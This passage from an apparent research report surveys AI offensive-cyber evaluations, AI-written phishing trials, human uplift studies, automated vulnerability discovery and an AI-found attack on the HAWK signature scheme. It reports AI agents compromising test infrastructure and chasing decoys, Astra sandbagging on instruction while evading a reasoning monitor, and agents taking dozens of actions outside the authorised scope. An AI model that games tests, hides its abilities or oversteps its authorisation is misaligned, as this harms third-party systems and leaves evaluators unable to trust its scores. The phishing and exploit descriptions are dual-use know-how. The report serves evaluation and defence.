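AISI then received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, the difference between the two models on The Last Ones could be partly luck.

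The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, ran ExploitBench and a set of 285 hard capture-the-flag exercises. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares Mythos Preview with the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI at the time, and with an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai:

| Percentage score | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) |
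|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 21.4 |
| Capture the flag | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 39.3 |

Mythos Preview was far better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, but GPT-5.5 had a small lead on puzzles, close to the margin of error. GPT-5.5 also led slightly on AISI's puzzles, scoring 71.4% on expert tasks to Mythos Preview's 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, thinks people were confused in the spring because they compared the two models on tests that both had nearly mastered. Newer exploit tests left more room for the stronger model to score higher. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that on another set of 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120.

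Later in July, CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. CAISI (2026) described the assessment as preliminary. The Decoder reports ExploitBench scores of 76.2 for leading US models, 32.2 for Kimi K3 and 24.4 for GLM-5.2. The US models achieved full code execution on 20 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K3 on none. GLM-5.2's score had risen by three points in about two weeks although Z.ai had not released a new version, so small differences between evaluations mean little.

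CAISI's scores also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 100% for Astra. CAISI ran its own version of the test and reports the share of progress signs a model achieved. OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ends in code execution.

### Longer tasks, doubling every few months

AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, defined as the time each task takes a human expert. It timed people on just over a third of its short tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI then uses a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths to calculate the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. This "time horizon" was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

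AISI fits an exponential curve through the best models at each date. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold per year. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or less than threefold growth per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both curves. AISI didn't know whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

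The direction of the trend is more certain than its rate. The estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and AISI calculated a similar figure, 4.2 months, from software engineering tests by METR, a research non-profit. But AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and little data on how long people take to do them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, including the longest, which takes 12 hours, so the tests can no longer show how long a task must be before the model begins to fail.

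The horizon also depends on how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) a model can use. AISI deliberately sets a low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare old and new models. Without this limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The trend is therefore better evidence of the pace of progress than of what a well-funded attacker could do today.

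### How far open-weight models trail

The delay before an open-weight model matches the best closed ones gives defenders time to prepare. AISI measures this delay by finding the closed model with scores most similar to the open-weight model's and counting the months between the two releases.

| Evaluation | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
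| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 4 months; 5 to the release of the parameters |

In July AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In December it judged that the gap had broadly held. CAISI also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, using a different method, a statistical model that combines results from several tests and accounts for each task's difficulty. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis by Barry, gives a somewhat longer gap of six to seven months and ranks the newer GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on a combined index.

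A lag measured in months can hide a large difference in ability if closed models have just improved sharply. In July, Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by 44 points on ExploitBench. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also reported no confirmed success for it on FrontierCyber, which tests models on real products. Kimi K3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at keeping a long attack going, which suggests that its main weakness was writing difficult exploits. AISI warned at the time that open-weight models might not repeat the spring jump. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since repeated it in simulated networks, but those results don't show whether it has caught up at writing exploits.

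A lead of four to seven months is close to the six-month delay in the race model. That delay cut the attackers' chance by about a third if defenders used it fully.

An attacker may not need to remove an open-weight model's training to refuse harmful requests. GLM-5.2 turned down most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused to continue on ten exploit-writing tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but usually complied when the testers tried again. Price isn't much of an obstacle either. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model made less progress.

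### From test scores to real attacks

The Last Ones has no staff watching for intruders and no software blocking them, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. A well-run company might notice the same noisy search through its network and stop the attack within minutes. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems after someone had given it access. Many real organisations still have such systems, including the slow-patching firms that Murphy and Stone worry about. The December ranges have stronger security, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on them are better evidence about ordinary companies than the April scores.

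A model may also remember published flaws from its training, as OpenAI found with ExploitBench. One test gave Astra a V8 flaw from 2023, which it failed to exploit. Astra then recalled another V8 flaw, from 2024, and used it to take control of the program. The attack would have worked on any machine missing both patches, but it didn't show that Astra could work out an exploit for an unfamiliar flaw.

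OpenAI responded with a new version of the test, described in its *Path to Astra* (2026), that uses 20 serious V8 flaws made public after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which repeats OpenAI's figures. The drop from 100% doesn't measure the effect of memory exactly, because the new flaws may be harder and OpenAI reports the results differently. But Astra still had a large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, and memory of old flaws can't explain that lead. During the test, Astra also used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

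Models were still making progress on The Last Ones when they reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit for its short tasks. AISI used a simple harness to estimate task length and did not tune its set-up to get the most from open-weight models. Both choices make the scores understate what a determined attacker could achieve. CAISI tested the public versions of US models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, so its results show what the models can do but overstate what an ordinary customer can get them to do.

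Cheating can inflate scores. A model that finds the answer file, or breaks into the computer that runs the test, may collect the flag without solving the task. OpenAI studied this after agents working on ExploitGym had compromised another company's systems. It placed decoy targets in the infrastructure surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none. The current version of ExploitGym keeps the test offline, but this works only if testers set it up correctly. Anthropic found four incidents in which a misconfiguration had connected hacking tests to the open internet.

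A model could also do badly on purpose, which would hide a dangerous ability. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it underperforms on purpose in hacking tests. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect a model that did.

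## Experiments with human participants

Researchers have to experiment on people to find out whether an office worker would click a link in a message a model wrote, or whether a beginner with the model could carry out an attack that used to be too hard. Test scores only measure what the model can do by itself. In these experiments, what the participants know about the study can change the result.

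### Phishing emails written by AI

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person, and a program can automate it in three stages. Given an email address, it first searches the web for pages that mention the address's owner. A language model then removes menus, footers and details about other people, and condenses the rest into a short profile of the target's job and interests. Finally, a model picks a plausible sender and writes the message, for example an invitation to a conference in the target's field.

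*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of an early automated spear phishing program on 101 people, recruited mainly through universities and randomly divided into four groups. In the group that received an ordinary spam email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that AI produced without help, and 56% for AI emails that a person had improved. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same trial, so its later date doesn't mean newer models.

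The tie between AI and the experts is weaker evidence than it looks. With about 25 people in each group, a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate from 35% to 72%. The experts wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person, so the trial couldn't show how AI compares with an expert who researches every target.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) compared phishing messages written by language models with messages written by a person, in a much larger trial of 7,741 staff at a German university. The models were small, open-weight and ran on one graphics processor. A senior security researcher wrote the human messages, spending five minutes reading about each of 100 people and two minutes writing to each.

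| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a human expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

The paper gives 10.0% for the AI's personalised emails because it divides those clicks by emails sent, not emails delivered. It concludes that personalisation by AI almost triples the click rate, but most people who got a generic email had no public information online, whereas everyone who got a personalised one did. Among people with public information, the generic emails had click rates of 3.3% to 7.6%, so in this fairer comparison personalisation came closer to doubling the rate than tripling it. The subject of the emails may explain part of that difference, since the generic ones were about a password reset or a staff survey and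 the personalised ones were mostly about academic events.

The human expert's emails had a higher click rate than the AI's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the expert's true click rate is probably between 17% and 34%. But the AI's emails cost less than three cents each, or about 30 cents per click, while the expert needed about half an hour of work per click. Like other cheap attacks, the AI's method is more useful to criminals who want access to any system than to spies with one particular target.

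More information about a target did not make the AI's emails more effective. People with short or medium-length profiles clicked about 12% of the time, and those with the longest profiles about 6%. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the specific details that make a message convincing. Stronger models may not have this weakness, since ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models in a small side test.

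In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of the volunteers (11%) clicked. The study had no comparison group that received human-written emails, so it shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people but not that it works better than human-written phishing. Eight of the 12 successful emails came from Meta's models and none from OpenAI's or DeepSeek's, but with so few clicks, this is weak evidence about which company's models are the most persuasive.

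### What participants know

The click rates of 54% in the 2024 trial and 11% and 10% in the other two can't be compared directly, because the researchers had told their participants different things. Those in the 2024 trial had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails", so they may have expected messages from strangers about their work and opened them more readily. The older volunteers knew that they were in a study about emails and received up to three within a few days, which Heiding and Lermen think made them more cautious.

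Staff at the German university had to take part, because the trial was part of their compulsory security training. This avoids the bias of studying volunteers. But the administration and staff council insisted on a warning, so everyone received one a week before the first email, with advice on spotting phishing. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people without such a warning clicked more often, so they treat their own click rates as a lower bound.

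The university's spam filter was set to let the trial's emails through, which could have raised the rates instead. This probably made little difference, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers checked. A click is also only the start of an attack, and none of these trials measured how many people would have gone on to enter a password.

Some researchers avoid sending deceptive emails. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) considered it ethically doubtful to test messages built from people's social media on those same people, so it asked participants to rate how suspicious AI-written and real phishing emails seemed. Ratings can show which emails are more believable, but people pay more attention when judging emails than when clearing an inbox.

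Studies of cloned voices and faces have the same problem, because participants usually know that some of the recordings or pictures are fake. *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai et al., 2023) tested 529 people on real and synthetic speech, and they spotted the fakes 73% of the time. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

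Synthetic faces were even harder to detect. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), Nightingale and Farid asked 315 people to tell real photographs from synthetic ones. Participants were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing, and a second group that received training reached 59%. The study used photographs of strangers, so it doesn't show how well people would detect a fake video of a colleague. The generators in all three studies are also now old. An employee who gets an unexpected call from the boss, as in the deepfake frauds that companies have reported, has less reason to be suspicious than any of these participants had.

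### Hacking with and without AI

There are still few controlled experiments on how much AI helps people hack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one that AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three chains of attack steps. Half of them, chosen at random, could use leading chatbots of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

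Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Most estimates of uplift were not statistically significant. If about half of the participants were novices, the 18-point difference could have a margin of error of about 20 points, so the results are consistent with both no effect and a very large one.

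Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues take this to mean that AI helped them get started and keep going more than it helped with each later step. Those who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, though this difference was not significant either. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times.

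Better models soon surpassed these results. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that people with a chatbot had failed to solve in eight hours. Running the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that required no hacking knowledge and intervened only when a process hung.

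This follow-up had no novices, so it measures what the agent can do, not what a beginner would do with it. One model also saved time and money by using progress that another had left on a target. Still, an agent removes most of the work that a person in the 2025 trial had to do to understand the chatbot's advice and carry it out.

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied people working with an AI agent. They recruited 40 participants for a penetration test, an authorised attack to find weaknesses, and paired them by experience. One member of each pair, chosen at random, got Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network, in which only one section was open to the outside. The researchers also ran the agent once on its own.

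| | People with AI | People without AI | AI alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Produced findings on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Took actions outside the authorised scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the benefit is less certain. AI raised the share of people who got into the internal network by 50 percentage points, but with 20 people in each group, the true difference could be from about 20 to 70 points. Someone working without AI had the highest individual score, 158.

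Screen recordings show what the participants contributed. One saw that the agent was making no progress against a content management system and sent it back to a finance application, through which it reached the internal network. The agent working alone kept attacking the content management system and never got further. Another participant accepted the agent's assessment that no opportunities remained, and stopped. A third received a similar assessment but told the agent to keep looking, and it gained access.

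Of the 13 people who got in with AI, 12 did so through the same finance application. Two people without AI got in through a router, which nobody with AI managed to do. If attackers' agents tend to favor the same route like this, defenders who run the same agent first may find and close the most likely one. They could still miss the route that a skilled person would take.

*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a three-day contest run by Hack The Box, a security training company, with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that didn't. Elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as those without it, while less skilled teams that used AI did worse than those that didn't. In RAND's trial, by contrast, novices gained more. The contest is weaker evidence than the trial, because able teams may have been quicker to adopt agents.

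Trials like these are hard to run. Yu and colleagues had to give every participant a separate network, record eight hours of work and have experts check 550 reported findings by hand. Criminals, the people of most interest, don't volunteer, and volunteers face no alarms or risk of arrest. AI also changes faster than researchers can finish a trial. RAND's participants stopped work in January 2026, and by April a publicly available AI agent could do what the participants had failed to do.

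### AI agents against professional testers

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents and ten professionals on a working university network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and had up to ten hours. The Stanford-led team also built its own harness, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model gives tasks to sub-agents and a separate module checks whether each reported flaw is real. The team ran ARTEMIS with two sets of models and counted only the first ten hours of its work.

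| | Reported | Valid | Cost per hour | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | About $60 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | $59 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | $18 | 7 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | Not given | 11 |
| Average of the ten professionals | 7.1 | 6.9 | About $60 | – |

The second place and the price of $18 an hour in the study's abstract belong to different versions of ARTEMIS. The version that came second cost about as much as a professional. The $18 version beat five of the ten people, and nearly half of its reports were wrong. The ranking also depends on a scoring system that rewards technical difficulty. The better version would have come third by number of valid findings alone.

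False alarms were much rarer among the professionals, eight of whom made none. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page, a mistake that a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once. ARTEMIS worked through text commands and struggled with graphical interfaces, so it missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. Using text commands helped it on an old server that modern browsers could not open. The professionals gave up on that server, but both versions of ARTEMIS broke in.

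Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found all four. Its main difficulty was therefore identifying what was worth attacking, not carrying out the attack. A year later, Yu's agent, which used a newer model, had a similar weakness. It made four times as many valid findings as the average person without AI, but never reached the internal network.

Both comparisons have limits. Ten professionals and two runs of ARTEMIS are too few for a statistical test, and Yu and colleagues ran their agent alone only once. Professional tests usually last one to two weeks, so ten hours may favour software that can examine several machines at once. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The results therefore show how well agents and people find flaws, not how well they would avoid detection.

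The price of ARTEMIS covers only the use of the models, not the researcher who watched each session, ready to stop it, or the IT employee who monitored the network. No agent in that study left the permitted area. Yu's agent, working alone, took 73 actions against targets that its instructions prohibited. Having a person in charge didn't reliably prevent such actions. Participants with AI took 505 in total, compared with eight by those without. Four people accounted for most of the 505. In one case, the agent included a forbidden network in a list of options, the participant picked it, and the agent treated the choice as permission.

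## AI searches for flaws in real software and cryptography

Most hacking tests use flaws that the testers planted or someone has already published, so they are weak evidence of whether a model can find new ones. To find out, researchers have used models to search widely used programs, and the mathematics behind encryption, for flaws nobody had reported.

### How a model searches a program

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses AI to search for software flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and give an AI agent a prompt of about a paragraph, asking it to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code and looks for an assumption that may be false, such as that a number in an incoming message never exceeds a certain size. It then writes an input that breaks the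 assumption and runs the program on it. If nothing goes wrong, the agent revises its guess or looks elsewhere in the code. If the program fails, the agent writes a report that includes the input so that others can reproduce the failure.

A large program can have thousands of files, so a model first rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. Code that reads data from the internet gets a high rating, and a list of constants gets a low one. The researchers then start a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest rated. Giving the agents different files makes them less likely to all find the same flaw. A final agent reads their reports and discards those about trivial problems.

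The method works best when a computer can confirm the result. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, and a tool called AddressSanitizer detects these very reliably. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser, and all 112 were real. Logic flaws are harder to confirm. A login page that lets people in without a password doesn't crash, so someone has to decide whether the program is doing what its makers intended.

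Fuzzing, an older automated method, feeds a program millions of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. It costs little to run and raises few false alarms, but it rarely finds flaws that need an unusual combination of conditions. FFmpeg, a library that many video services use, contained such a flaw. It numbers the sections of each video frame and reserves the number 65,535 to mean "no section". If a frame has 65,536 sections, a real section gets the reserved number, and FFmpeg then writes outside its memory. Normal video has a handful of sections per frame, so random changes are very unlikely to produce that many. Fuzzers and human reviewers missed the flaw for 16 years before Mythos Preview found it.

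### What the searches found

In 2024, Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, had an early success when it found a flaw in SQLite that was fixed before release. Google's researchers had given the agent recent changes to the code and asked it to look for related mistakes. They then fuzzed SQLite for 150 processor-hours without finding the same flaw.

Mythos Preview needed less direction. In early 2026, Anthropic used it to search some of the world's most carefully checked software:

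| Target | Size of search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 1,000 runs, under $20,000 | Several dozen findings. The worst, 27 years old, let an outsider crash a machine over the network. |
| FFmpeg | Several hundred runs, about $10,000 | Several flaws, including the 16-year-old one, which would be hard to exploit |
| FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers | Hundreds of files in several hours | A 17-year-old flaw and an exploit that gives full control of a server |
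| Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system | Several thousand scans | Flaws that outsiders could trigger, but no working attack from outside. Nearly a dozen exploits that give an ordinary user full control. |

The run that found the worst OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A better measure is the cost of the whole search, which averaged a few hundred dollars per finding.

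The FreeBSD flaw, CVE-2026-4747, was in the system's file-sharing service. The service copied part of an incoming message into a 96-byte space but accepted up to 400 bytes. The excess overwrote neighbouring memory, which let anyone who could reach the service over the internet take over the machine without a password. Two common protections against such attacks did not apply to this code. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote the exploit without human help after the initial request.

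FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed the flaw by patching it in March 2026. Their advisory credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" but doesn't name the model. The evidence that it was Mythos Preview comes from Carlini's own account, as a post in the FreeBSD forum thread *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude* points out.

The model can also exploit flaws that are already public, known as n-days. Anthropic gave it a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model chose 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. This makes n-days more dangerous for organisations that take weeks to install patches.

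Since then the search has grown much larger. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what its models, including Mythos Preview, have found in open-source software:

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models proposed | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| The firms judged real | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Maintainers received after such a review | 1,862 |
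| Maintainers received directly from Anthropic, without one | 3,225 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The 94.2% rate is based on reviews by firms that Anthropic engaged, not by the maintainers. It includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainers may not consider worth fixing. The firms have reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, prioritizing the most serious, so the rate may differ for the rest.

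The count doesn't show how many reports the maintainers agreed with, since "acknowledged" means only that they replied. Patches are better evidence of agreement. Maintainers have patched 12% of the flaws reported to them, and the share they accept is at least that high, because patches take time.

Severity ratings come mostly from the model and the outside firms. In an early sample of 198 reports, human reviewers gave the same rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Of the 95 CVE entries that Anthropic had listed publicly by November, 52 are rated high or critical and eight are rated low. One of the critical flaws, in the chat program Rocket.Chat, let outsiders act as administrators.

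Anthropic says human review limits the number of flaws it reports. In terms of the race model, AI has helped defenders find flaws faster, but the time to protection has not shortened to match. Project Glasswing gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview in an attempt to give defenders a head start.

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that its agent Codex Security had examined 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity flaws. These figures count the tool's reports, not flaws that maintainers confirmed. The two new flaws that GPT-6 Astra used while taking an exploit test are far fewer, but they are stronger evidence because the model had to make them work in an attack.

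### Whether the model or the harness matters

AISLE, a security company with its own system for finding flaws, argued in April 2026 that the system around the model matters more than the model. It showed the FreeBSD flaw to eight models, including small open-weight ones, and all eight detected it. If any competent model can find such flaws with a good system around it, restricting the best models will do little to stop attackers.

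However, AISLE had given the models the vulnerable function, which made the task much easier than finding it among the operating system's many files. Suppose one of a program's 10,000 functions is flawed, and a model always detects the flaw when shown that function but also wrongly flags one sound function in ten. Searching the whole program would then produce about 1,000 false alarms. Lin and colleagues saw a similar difference when they gave ARTEMIS hints.

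A good harness could partly make up for this by testing each alarm and discarding the false ones. AISLE's experiment did not show that a small model could complete such a search. It also tested only detection, not exploitation, as even the hostile *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* acknowledges.

That article makes a different objection. FreeBSD's code has the same origin as code maintained by MIT. MIT fixed the flaw in its version in 2007, but FreeBSD imported the unfixed code a year later. The article concludes that Mythos Preview had seen MIT's fix in its training data and merely retrieved it. The model may well have seen the fix, which weakens Carlini and colleagues' argument that a model can't have remembered a flaw that nobody had reported. But recognising an old mistake in another program is useful to attackers and defenders, and people had failed to spot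 this one for 17 years. Memory of the fix also wouldn't explain the exploit.

The best way to separate the two effects is to run different models on the same tests. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Less serious crashes, from about 7,000 starting points in open-source software | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Full control of a program in the same test | 0 | 10 |
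| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |

The newer model caused about twice as many minor crashes, but the difference in working exploits was far larger. The choice of model therefore seems to matter most for turning a flaw into an attack. An older or smaller model in a good harness may find flaws well enough to do harm, especially if a published patch reveals the flaw's location. Carlini and colleagues mention that another company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw too, but only with human guidance.

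### The attack on HAWK

Mythos Preview also found flaws in cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use for encryption. One flaw in wolfSSL let attackers forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. The maintainers could patch these flaws because they were programming mistakes. Correcting a program's code can't repair a flaw in the mathematics of a cryptographic scheme.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that uses a mathematical flaw in HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures prove that a message or software update comes from the right sender. HAWK had reached the third round of a NIST competition for signatures that quantum computers could not forge.

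HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with many dimensions. Its designers started with a simple grid and disguised it, so that an attacker must work out how the disguised grid matches the original. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid would help an attacker, but did not know whether anyone could find one. Mythos Preview found one and used it in an attack that recovers the secret key by repeatedly finding the shortest distance between points in a smaller grid. The smaller grid has n/2 + 1 dimensions, where n measures the size of the HAWK key, which gives 129 dimensions for the smallest version, HAWK-256.

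The difficulty of this problem grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a smaller grid greatly reduces the work. The expected number of steps needed to break HAWK-256 fell from 2^64 to 2^38, or about 67 million times fewer. HAWK-256 is a weakened version that the designers provided as a challenge, and the attack takes a few hours. The full-strength versions remain impractical to break, but their keys would have to be twice as large to provide the intended security. HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and larger keys would remove most of that advantage. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition on July 29, 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack.

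The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The supervising researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on matters such as how the agents should track their ideas. Two agents found the decisive idea together. One had dismissed it as unworkable, but the other developed it and eventually persuaded the first.

Specialists disagree about how impressive this was. Cong Ling, who had worked on other attacks on HAWK, wrote to colleagues that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis", meaning the breaking of cryptographic schemes. But in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and Daan van Gent, whose earlier work the attack uses, thinks only a modest step was missing. A person reached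 similar results later the same week.

In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green also finds no fundamentally new mathematics in the attack, but he considers this a reason for concern. If applying known tools thoroughly is enough to weaken a scheme that experts had studied for years, other schemes may have similar weaknesses. There have never been enough cryptographers to try every known tool on every scheme, and AI can do much of the remaining work.

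AI can also help show that an attack doesn't work. In June 2026, Ling and three colleagues proposed a much faster attack on HAWK, but the attack depended on several unproved assumptions. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes using Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to implement it over two days. The attack succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a tiny version of HAWK and in none of 51 trials on a version twice the size. Saarinen traced the failure to one of the assumptions, which was false.

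### Other attacks and the problem of checking them

Most other published results concern deliberately weakened versions of a scheme. Many ciphers scramble a message in repeated rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin.

| Target | Result | How researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| AES, the most widely used cipher, with 7 of its 10 rounds | An attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but still far from practical | Two researchers studied it for nearly a month |
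| LEA, a cipher for small devices, with 13 of its 24 rounds | Recovers the key in under an hour on a desktop computer | They ran the attack on random keys |
| A 2023 challenge based on the McEliece encryption scheme | Recovers the key in about six minutes on a laptop | They compared the recovered key with the public one |

The AES result is the least useful to an attacker, who would have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, but its development shows how the model works. Mythos Preview at first responded that the task was impossible, and a researcher had to tell it several times to look for new ideas. It then developed the attack over several days with almost no help. The LEA attack is a much larger improvement. Earlier methods needed about 2^98 pairs of messages, while the new one needs fewer than 2^30 messages.

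Saarinen's AI-assisted experiments led to an improved version of another team's attack on the McEliece scheme. The improved attack works only on certain unusually weak settings and does not break the standard version. But the result suggests that researchers outside the large AI companies can also make this kind of progress.

An attack that runs from start to finish is easy to check, because anyone can test whether it recovers a key. The AES attack is far too slow to run, so people had to verify the argument by hand. Green expects this kind of checking to slow progress, since models are still better at producing results that look right than results that are right. Proofs that a computer can check will help, but someone still has to check that they prove the right claim.

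Green expects AI to make more progress against public-key cryptography than against ciphers such as AES. Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate securely and sign messages. It needs mathematical problems with a special structure that lets only the owner of a secret key solve them easily, and attackers can try to exploit that structure. Ciphers don't need it, so their designers can make them as messy as they like.

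### Weaknesses in encryption already in use

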